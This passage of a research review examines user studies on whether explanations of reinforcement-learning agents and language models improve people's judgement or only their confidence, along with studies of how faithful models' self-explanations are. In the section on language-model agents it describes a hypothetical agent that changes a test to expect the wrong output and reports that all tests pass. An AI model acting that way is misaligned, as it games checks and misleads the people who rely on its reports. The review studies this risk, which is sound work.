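Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, used a control group and measured both accuracy and confidence. Their agent plans a route using its designers' model of the building, so it isn't strictly a reinforcement-learning agent, but it still makes a series of decisions and trades off several objectives.

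The agent was a robot that had to deliver a package while balancing travel time, the risk of collisions and intrusion into private areas. Each participant received a list of costs, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available by those costs. It was in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned its route with different priorities. Participants rated their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 4.

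The 49 people in the control group saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw up to three alternative routes and the robot's reasons for rejecting them. For example, they might read that another route would be 5 minutes shorter but that the robot rejected it because it would add 0.4 expected collisions.

Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 and raised confidence by 0.42 points. For a typical participant, the regression estimates work out as follows:

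| Group | Correct when the robot shared the person's priorities | Correct when it didn't | Confidence (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68% | 44% | 2.8 |
| Explanation | 89% | 75% | 3.2 |

When the robot had different priorities, people without explanations did slightly worse than chance, yet they were about as confident as when it shared their priorities. This is the same kind of overconfidence as in the Ms. Pac-Man survey, and it arose without explanations. Explanations made these mistakes much rarer, but people in both groups were still worse at judging a robot with different priorities, and their confidence didn't fall to match.

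The task also made the explanations unusually useful. Participants could calculate whether each alternative route was better than the robot's choice. Explanations of a trained neural network rarely make checking this easy, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to XRL.

### Ratings compared with performance

Researchers more often ask people to rate an explanation than to rate their confidence in an answer. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.38 for "confident", 4.00 for "predictable" and 4.75 for "reliable", and interprets them as a strong level of trust. Two larger studies suggest that such ratings can be poor predictors of how well people perform.

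Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran a study at Georgia Tech in which 286 people answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people with the help of a virtual assistant. One group saw only the assistant's suggestions, and seven others also saw some type of explanation, such as a decision tree or a similar past case. The assistant was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and its explanations then supported the wrong answer. The assistant wasn't a reinforcement-learning agent, and the researchers wrote its explanations themselves.

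Counterfactual explanations got the highest ratings. They described how the situation would have to change for the second most likely answer to become the right one. Participants gave them an average of 177 on a 30-item questionnaire about explanations, significantly more than the 158 from people who saw none. But accuracy, trust and willingness to accept the assistant's advice didn't differ significantly between the groups. Across all participants, ratings were weakly correlated with accuracy (0.15) and much more strongly with trust (0.56).

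The counterfactual explanations improved ratings without a detectable improvement in performance, but with about 36 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. The questionnaire is also a bit suspect, because people who had seen no explanations averaged 158 on questions about "the explanations", while choosing the middle option every time would give 120. They may have been rating the assistant's suggestions instead.

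*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) found that people preferred a format that helped them less. The 231 participants watched four 8-second clips of a simulated car on a highway and predicted the car's next few actions. They then made the same predictions with an explanation of the car's policy, presented as a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program. All four formats contained the same rules, which the car actually followed.

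People with the decision tree got more predictions right than people with either kind of text, by an estimated difference of a little over one clip out of four. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, on questions such as whether it would improve their performance. They didn't find the tree harder to use than the text, so difficulty alone probably doesn't fully explain its lower usefulness rating. Trust didn't differ significantly between the formats.

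Some of the ratings also depended on things other than the explanation. Before making any predictions, participants watched a video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. The same policy controlled the car in both videos. People who saw it succeed had a more positive attitude to the "explainable agent" but didn't predict its actions any better.

This study collected nearly everything needed to test whether explanations raise confidence more than accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in every prediction, both before and after they saw the explanation. But Tambwekar and Gombolay combined confidence and accuracy into one score:

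score = Σ(confidence × correctness) after − Σ(confidence × correctness) before

Each answer earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the participant's confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1. A participant who gets the same three of four clips right both times, but doubles their confidence in every answer from 0.4 to 0.8, raises their total from 0.8 to 1.6. Their score is therefore +0.8, even though they predict no better and are now twice as confident in their mistake. The researchers also report scores without the confidence weighting, but they don't report confidence by itself. Because the round with explanations always came second, practice might account for some of the change in either measure.

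### Checking an agent from its formal specification

Another way to describe an agent is to give a formal specification, which states precisely what the agent may and must do. Engineers write these specifications in temporal logic, a mathematical language for rules about time. For example, one might require a robot to reach its goal eventually and always stay more than two squares away from any opponent. Many researchers call such specifications interpretable, but *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it with people.

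In one test, 62 people saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag and a specification for their team. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no such plan was possible. Average accuracy was only 45%, with three options. Translating the specification's symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference, though people tended to prefer the English version.

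Participants were almost equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (an effect size of 0.09, where 0.2 usually counts as small). The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better on the task, but they were highly confident whether or not they were right.

People were especially likely to approve specifications that allowed their team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This could also explain some of the misplaced confidence, since finding a winning plan is some evidence that the specification is safe, but not enough.

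In *STL*, a 2024 follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to make people check more carefully. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before approving a specification, or one losing route before rejecting it. One of these groups also got feedback on whether its routes obeyed the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes. The groups that drew routes took about twice as long, but their accuracy, 66% without feedback and 67% with it, was not significantly better than the control group's 62%. Guessing would give 50%.

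Confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups, or between right and wrong answers within any group. People who drew routes without feedback seemed more confident when they were right (p = 0.040), but the difference didn't meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set for multiple tests.

Everyone in both experiments saw a specification, because the task makes no sense without one, so the results can't show that specifications make people more confident. But they show that people can have an exact and complete description of what an agent may do and still be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

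## Can people use explanations to choose the better agent?

In the experiments below, video clips of well-chosen behaviour helped people tell which of two agents performs better. Saliency maps and counterfactual images didn't reliably help people choose, although the counterfactual images did help them understand the agents.

### How an agent comparison works

In an agent comparison, researchers first train several agents that differ in a controlled way, for example by stopping one agent's training early or changing its reward. They run each agent many times and record its average score. Participants then watch selected behaviour from two of the agents, sometimes with a further explanation, and choose one. Each participant's result is the share of pairs for which they chose the agent with the higher average score.

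Researchers often ask participants to choose an agent to play on their behalf, and pay them a few cents extra for a correct choice. This measures trust through a decision instead of a rating.

People who have never watched either agent can only guess which is better, so including a group that sees nothing wouldn't make sense. The comparison group usually watches ordinary clips of the agents instead. Most results are therefore about which clips to show or what an explanation adds to the clips.

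### Picking the moments that matter

Much of an agent's behaviour is uninformative. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their algorithm instead builds a strategy summary, a handful of clips meant to represent the whole policy. It scores each state s by its importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the available actions a

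As before, Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects from action a. Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with a ghost just above. The agent expects 200 points from going left, 190 from going right, 180 from going down and 20 from going up. The importance is 200 − 20 = 180. In an empty corridor, the agent might expect 205 points from going left and 200 from going right, for an importance of 5. The junction makes a better clip because a mistake there would lose many more points.

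In the experiments, the algorithm ran each agent through 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps. Once it had five, it replaced the least important clip whenever it found a more important one. Each clip showed what led up to the important state and what happened after it. Viewers would learn little from five near-identical escapes from ghosts, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

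Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for different lengths of time to produce low-, medium- and high-quality agents. In the first experiment, 40 people compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's games. They chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either of the other two. In a second experiment with 48 people, participants did even better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, especially on the hardest pair. Participants also rated the HIGHLIGHTS summaries as more helpful, so in this case their ratings agreed with their performance.

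The formula works less well when an agent has many actions. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine, some of them redundant, and a trained agent may ignore several of these. The low Q-values of the ignored actions are then a poor indication of danger. Several later studies therefore use the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, so a state counts as important only if one action is clearly the best. At the junction above, that gap is only 10, because going right is almost as good as going left.

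Both formulas rely on the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. An agent that never learned to avoid ghosts might expect similar rewards in every direction at the junction. Its summary could then leave out the moment that would best reveal the problem.

### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS also summarizes each agent separately. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two good agents may find the same moments important and handle them in the same way. Their summaries would look alike even if the agents behaved very differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states where the two policies choose different actions:

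π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At every step, the software checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. When their actions differ, the software lets the Disagreer play for a few steps, records the result, and rewinds to the disagreement so the Leader can continue. The agents then swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up. Viewers see both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation.

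Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how much the end points differ in value:

importance = |V(end of Leader's path) − V(end of Disagreer's path)|

V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of how good a state is, after rescaling each agent's estimates to run from 0 to 1. If the agents rate the end of the Leader's path at 0.9 and 0.8, and the end of the Disagreer's path at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. If the paths meet again, the importance is 0.

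Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent with a limited view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better agent. Some rejected the expert because it seemed indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which the frog hopped around between logs. People who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs. (The answer key is a little shaky for the closest pair, since each average came from only ten games.)

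The two groups didn't differ significantly in confidence or satisfaction, even though the people with the more useful summaries judged much better. This is the reverse of the usual worry that explanations make people surer without improving their judgment. The people with the less useful summaries didn't realize they were at a disadvantage, so a developer couldn't have found out which summaries worked by asking users how confident they felt.

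The method was less impressive at showing how agents differ in style. In a second experiment, 45 people watched simulated cars on a highway and judged which car had more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement clips led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS clips for one of the two pairs of cars (p = 0.014). But this was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping car happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other car had learned to prefer.

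### What saliency maps and counterfactual images add

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people who are already watching clips. They trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one only on power pills, and one with a large extra penalty for being eaten by a ghost. They split 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and two saw random clips, and one group of each kind also saw saliency maps over the video. The table shows how often people chose the agent with the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

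| | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips |
|---|---|---|
| Without saliency maps | 54% | 70% |
| With saliency maps | 65% | 71% |

Without saliency maps, people did significantly better with the selected clips than with the random ones (p = 0.014). Adding saliency maps made almost no difference to how well people did with the selected clips. The maps may have helped with the random clips, but the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Confidence again differed little between the groups.

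Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their choices, and the maps were easy to misread. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely. They took this to mean that it was considering more information, when it actually hadn't yet learned what was important.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tried counterfactual images instead. These are altered game screens on which the agent would supposedly choose a different action. For example, Pac-Man might avoid the shortest route to a pill, but take it in an altered image with no ghost nearby. A viewer can then infer that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

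Participants saw five important moments for each of three agents. One agent had learned from the normal score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts. Another had learned only from eating power pills, and the third from staying alive. Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, a task close to goal identification. They then chose which agent should play for them, once to score points and once to survive as long as possible.

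On the first task, people who saw no counterfactual images averaged 0.80 out of 3, people who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and people who saw images from the new method averaged 1.65. The new method's group scored significantly higher than either of the others. Part of this advantage might come from how participants were excluded. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and removed those who never looked at the images, wrote nonsense or finished suspiciously fast. That left 23 people in the new method's group and all 30 in the group without images, so the new method's group may have been more careful on average.

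On the second task, the groups did not differ significantly. Huber, Demmler and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know the game well enough to judge which strategy suits which purpose. The survival agent lasted about 6,490 steps per game and scored 944 points, while the blue-ghost agent lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. People often assume that an agent that lives longer will collect more points. Those who do would pick the wrong agent even if they understood both perfectly.

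When the researchers fed the new method's images back to the Ms. Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method's images. People can apparently learn which objects matter from images that often misrepresent what the agent would do, perhaps by noticing which objects keep changing. A good score on this task is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

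### Did these studies find high confidence and poor performance?

The counterfactual study doesn't support the interpretation of Towers and colleagues, who read it and another earlier study as showing high confidence and poor performance. Its main measures were understanding, choice of agent and satisfaction, not confidence. Satisfaction didn't rise, and the group that understood the agents best was less satisfied than the group that understood them worst. After the first task, the control group, which saw no counterfactual images, gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the older method. For the new method, the researchers tested only whether ratings were higher than the control group's, and the result (p = 0.996) means they were clearly lower.

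The other study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* by Septon, Huber and colleagues, included 127 people who saw simulated cars on a highway and 159 who saw Ms. Pac-Man agents. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent favored, or whether it favored neither, rather than choosing between agents. The moments they saw were either selected by HIGHLIGHTS or sampled at random. Some groups watched video clips of these moments, while others saw still images with reward bars.

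Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments, even though the people who saw them had no video. HIGHLIGHTS clips improved accuracy over random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man. Septon and colleagues concede that reward bars may have suited the task too well, because they directly show which rewards the agent expects. Average confidence was above the middle of the scale in both environments. Reward bars didn't noticeably raise it compared with HIGHLIGHTS clips, although they made people more accurate.

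"Poor performance", as Towers and colleagues describe it, is also too harsh for the study as a whole. According to Huber, Demmler and colleagues, people with reward bars achieved 60% of the maximum score, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three options. Some agents were much harder to judge, such as a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw only clips judged its preferences correctly 18% to 26% of the time, while the figures with reward bars were 44% and 55%. The description may fit people who judged such agents from clips alone, but it doesn't fit those who saw reward bars, the explanation the study was mainly testing.

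### Judging an updated agent

People may also have to choose between an agent and its updated version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this choice with 280 people. The agent moved around a grid, gaining points for collecting blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and each step. Participants watched it play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then searched a small bank of trained policies similar to the current one and offered the policy that best matched the corrections.

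The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Three groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep. One group watched both versions on the board the group had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group learned only that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new version. Everyone went through five rounds.

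An update can improve the agent on one board and make it worse on most others. To find out which version was really better, Solomon and colleagues averaged each version's score over 18 boards. The difference between the groups was largest for harmful updates:

- People who watched the contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time.
- People who watched the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time (p = 0.0002).

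For helpful updates, the two groups did about equally well by this measure.

Solomon and colleagues conclude that contrasting demonstrations counter people's tendency to assume that their feedback helped. This is plausible, but the people who watched the corrected board had another reason to accept bad updates. The software had chosen the new policy partly to match their corrections on that board. In the control group, updates improved the agent's score on the corrected board 74% of the time, but improved its average score over all the boards only 65% of the time. Some people who accepted a harmful update may therefore have correctly seen that the agent did better on the corrected board. The control group couldn't reject updates, so the study doesn't directly measure what people assume when they see no demonstration.

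At the end, participants could play for a bonus themselves or let their agent play for them. Among people who had seen contrasting boards, those who handed over control had significantly better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such difference. This is fairly good evidence of trust calibration that satisfaction ratings would not have revealed, since they averaged 4.90 for the contrasting boards and 4.98 for the corrected boards, with no significant difference.

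The software found the contrasting board by calculating both versions' true scores on the available boards, but a developer who can do that can also average the scores and pick the better version without asking anyone. Human judgement is most useful when nobody can write down the true reward, and in that case the software needs another way to choose boards. DISAGREEMENTS offers one by using the agents' own estimates of value, though these may be wrong.

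### Would the test work for language-model agents?

None of these experiments used language-model agents, but the same basic design would work for them too. Researchers could give two coding agents the same set of bugs and use hidden tests to find out which agent fixes more. Participants would see some of each agent's work and choose an agent for the next job. As in Ms. Pac-Man, the question would have to state the purpose, because the agent that fixes more bugs may also break more working code.

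Side-by-side voting sites look similar, but ordinary votes have no answer key. A visitor makes a request, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. If most visitors prefer one agent, the site records it as the better one, whether or not its work is correct. Votes directly measure preference, but they measure people's ability to choose the better agent only if someone also checks the work independently.

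The main threat to either test is that people may choose the agent with the better-written explanation instead of the one with the better policy. A Ms. Pac-Man agent can't describe itself, and the same algorithm selects the clips for both agents in a pair, but a language-model agent does the work and also writes the explanation. Suppose two agents must fix the program that prints the wrong date. One fixes the code and leaves a terse note. The other changes the test to expect the wrong date and writes a clear, friendly summary saying that all tests now pass. Someone who reads only the two messages could easily choose the second agent.

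Reading the whole trace might not solve this. Some Frogger participants marked down the best agent because it looked indecisive. A language-model agent that considers several options and backtracks in its reasoning trace could make the same impression, while one that commits to a bad plan at once might seem more competent. Writing quality won't always mislead people, since a more capable model may also write better. It is most likely to determine how people vote when the agents' work is hard to check.

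Researchers can test for this by attaching two differently written explanations to the same piece of work. If people consistently prefer one, their votes depend partly on the writing. Researchers can also have a single person or program describe both agents' work in the same style. *From Actions to Words* (2025) studies written summaries of reinforcement-learning agents and uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

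The methods for selecting clips would need more changes. HIGHLIGHTS requires a Q-value for every available action, but a language-model agent can write almost any command and usually has no such values. Selecting clips where the agents disagree is more promising because it uses the actions they choose. Researchers would have to compare those actions, such as which file each agent edits, rather than the exact text, since two models will rarely use the same words. They would also need to rewind the task after each disagreement, which software can do for files in a test environment but not for an email that has been sent.

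## Do a language model's explanations help people or other models predict its answers?

A language model's explanations seem to give people very little help in predicting its answers, though researchers have rarely tested this. In the only experiment below that tested people both with and without the explanations, people became much more confident but hardly any more accurate. Other language models have made better use of explanations, but mostly on simple tasks such as classifying patient records. When the behaviour they had to predict was surprising, explanations didn't help them either.

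### How counterfactual prediction works

In counterfactual prediction, people see how a model answered one question and then predict its answer to an altered version. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answered no. Participants then had to predict its answer if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

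Without an explanation, a participant might guess yes because the follow-up removes the obvious obstacle. GPT-4's explanation partly supports that guess, because it gave the different shapes and weights as a reason. But GPT-4 also wrote that Oscars are awards, not targets, and that bowling would probably damage them. Modifying their shape changes neither, so a careful reader can find support for both answers.

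The researchers also asked GPT-4 the follow-up question and compared each prediction with GPT-4's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Asking people to predict the original answer would have been pointless, because GPT-4 ended its explanation by repeating that the answer was no.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* reports the first test of this kind with people. The models were classifiers of film reviews and income records, not language models that explain themselves. Students predicted each classifier's output for edited inputs, first without explanations and then with them. Half of the edits left the output unchanged, so a student who always predicted a change would score 50%. Without explanations, students averaged 63%.

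Only one of the five explanation methods significantly improved students' predictions (by 9.5 percentage points, p = 0.032). It compared the input with a similar example. Even if none of the methods helped, there would be roughly a 15% chance that at least one would do that well by luck. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for the output, but their ratings didn't predict whether they were right about the model's output on the edited input.

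In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the test to explanations that language models write. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. Most readers would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when the researchers asked, it answered no.

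Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation, and people worked out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers set aside the follow-ups that the explanation didn't settle, about four in ten. On the rest, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the implied answer 77% to 84% of the time when the original questions came from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. This score, which the researchers call precision, had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were.

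Precision doesn't measure how much the explanations helped, because the study had no condition without them. People might have predicted many of the same answers from GPT-4's original answer alone.

### More confident, hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Their 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first round, they saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted yes or no, and wrote a short reason. In the second round, they did the same with GPT-4's explanation on the screen. Some explanations were reasoning traces and others were post-hoc.

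Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions of each of seven types, that is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Language models wrote three of the types from scratch, and the other four edited the original question in a set way:

| Type of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
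| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption (suppose the sea were 4,000 metres higher) | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word (a "car" becomes a "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |

Guessing would give 50%. When the follow-up changed an assumption, people did worse than that even with the explanation in front of them.

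Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, although they call the improvement modest and uneven. They report no significance test for it and acknowledge that the study was too small to measure small effects well. The rise in confidence is much more striking. Average confidence was 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident" on their scale, yet people were still wrong more than a third of the time.

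As with the Ms. Pac-Man survey, a rating scale can't show exactly how overconfident people were. But their confidence rose while their accuracy barely changed, so they were either too unsure in the first round or too sure in the second. It's more likely that they were too sure in the second, since 63% accuracy isn't far above guessing.

It's less clear that the explanations caused the rise. The explanation round always came second and used the same questions, so people may have felt surer because they had already thought about them. A control group that answered twice without explanations would separate the two effects. The student experiment in *Evaluating Explainable AI* used the same order and has the same problem. Practice would more likely inflate the gain in accuracy than hide it, so the explanations may have contributed even less than 2 points.

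The instructions may also have raised confidence. Their sample reasons for the first round included one from someone who was unsure, while those for the second round all quoted an explanation that made the answer clear. The instructions also described the explanation as the model's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it was about the original question. Anyone who took this literally would have read the last line of the bowling explanation as the answer they had to predict. Some participants clearly understood the task, since they wrote about conditions that had changed between the two questions, but even a few who misunderstood would have raised the average confidence.

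### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

The reasons that participants wrote down suggest why their confidence did not match their accuracy. Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 explained that programmes such as the National School Lunch Program give free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant took eligibility as the rule, reasoned that few US students are guaranteed lunch at school, and used this to predict the next answer. This resembles the grid experiment, in which people learned that blue shapes were dangerous and could apply that rule to any map.

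In another case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine GPT-4's next answer. In such cases, people could switch from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Both participants found a relevant statement in the explanation and applied it to the new question. Readers can't tell whether a model's stated reasons will match its answers to new questions. An explanation can make them more confident either way, but it improves their predictions only if the reasons match those answers.

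Many explanations made no difference to people's predictions. When the follow-up was nearly the same as the original question, people usually assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, and they were usually right. Explanations often didn't cover follow-ups that changed an important condition. For example, GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and one participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer under the new conditions.

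### When other models make the predictions

Researchers can also have language models make the predictions, which lets them test far more explanations than a group of people could read. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 models, from very small open models to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Their questions came from seven datasets. In one, a model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. In others, it decides whether an employee will quit, whether a person earns over $50,000, or whether a car should swerve to hit one group of pedestrians instead of another. For the altered version, the researchers usually chose a real record that differed from the original in at most two details, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain, because invented edits can produce patients who make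 no medical sense.

Five predictor models then predicted the answer to the altered version, with and without the explanation. To compare the results, Mayne and colleagues define normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible gain. An increase in accuracy from 60% to 65% gives an NSG of 12.5%, while an increase from 90% to 95% gives 50%, because it removes half of the remaining errors. An NSG of 0 means that explanations made no difference, and a negative NSG that they made predictions worse.

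GPT-5.2 is a typical example. The predictors were right about its answers 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% of the time with them:

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 35%

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to a simulatability gain of 4 to 11 percentage points. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study had an NSG of about 5%. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but the leading companies' larger models showed no clear advantage over their smaller ones.

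Even the best possible predictor couldn't reach an NSG of 100%, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum as 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so this randomness explains only a minority of the remaining errors.

NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it swerved and killed the men again.

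Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, and the smallest models had the highest rates. These figures probably overstate how often explanations misled the predictors, because an explanation can count as highly misleading even if the predictors would have been wrong without it.

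### Do models know something special about themselves?

A model's explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, whether or not they were the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example), using only models that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better for every family of models:

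| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2's explanation focused mainly on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's gave several reasons, including low pay and a junior position. In the altered version, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the explanation by the model they were predicting, and all five were wrong when they read the other model's explanation.

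Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. The advantage is consistent but small. An explanation from an outside model, which had no access to the process that produced the answer, gave 88% to 95% of the benefit.

This matters because Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness. If an outsider's explanation can score nearly as high, a high NSG mainly shows that the explanation contains good reasons for the answer. The gap between the two columns is better evidence of faithfulness than either column alone.

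Explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the predictors more cautious about expecting any change. People who don't overpredict changes would benefit less.

### Explanations of surprising behaviour

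In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results. They studied behaviour that was hard to explain. Their software sends a model many requests, mostly from real users, and collects 30 replies to each. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for something unexpected in the replies. It then edits the request in various ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

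Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it misstated the function's range, claiming for instance that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the model had apparently relied on the misleading names rather than the arithmetic.

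In the prediction test, a predictor model was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The edits that made little or no difference were still plausible, because the investigator had chosen to try them.

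Karvonen and colleagues used five models as predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each one either the conversation alone or the conversation plus an explanation by the model that had behaved oddly. Explanations by Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B didn't improve the predictions.

The researchers then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of the investigator's explanations, which included the supporting experiments. Afterward, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones. The models had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and these claims were often wrong.

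An explanation improves a prediction if it is more reliable than what the reader would have worked out alone. A weak predictor can't infer much from a long conversation, so even an unreliable hint is useful. A strong predictor already guesses well, and it loses accuracy when it drops a good guess for a worse one suggested by the explanation. Mayne and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern. Their weakest predictor improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, while their strongest improved only from 79.4% to 84.2%.

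Training the Qwen models to answer yes or no about the same edits worked much better. They were almost as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. So a model can learn to predict its own behaviour fairly well without learning to explain it in a way that helps others.

### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest, probably correctly, that the results differ because of the tasks. A patient record contains about ten details, and most readers know which of them might point to heart disease. The model's explanation identifies the ones that mattered, and the altered record changes one or two details. By contrast, few people would suspect that a function's input names had caused an arithmetic error. If the model can't identify this cause either, its explanation can't include it.

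The experiment with swapped explanations supports this account. Most of the benefit that Mayne and colleagues measured came from reasons that another capable model would also give. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, so the obvious reasons were often wrong. The moral dilemmas may be an intermediate case because the task is simple but the model's stated principle may not decide its answer.

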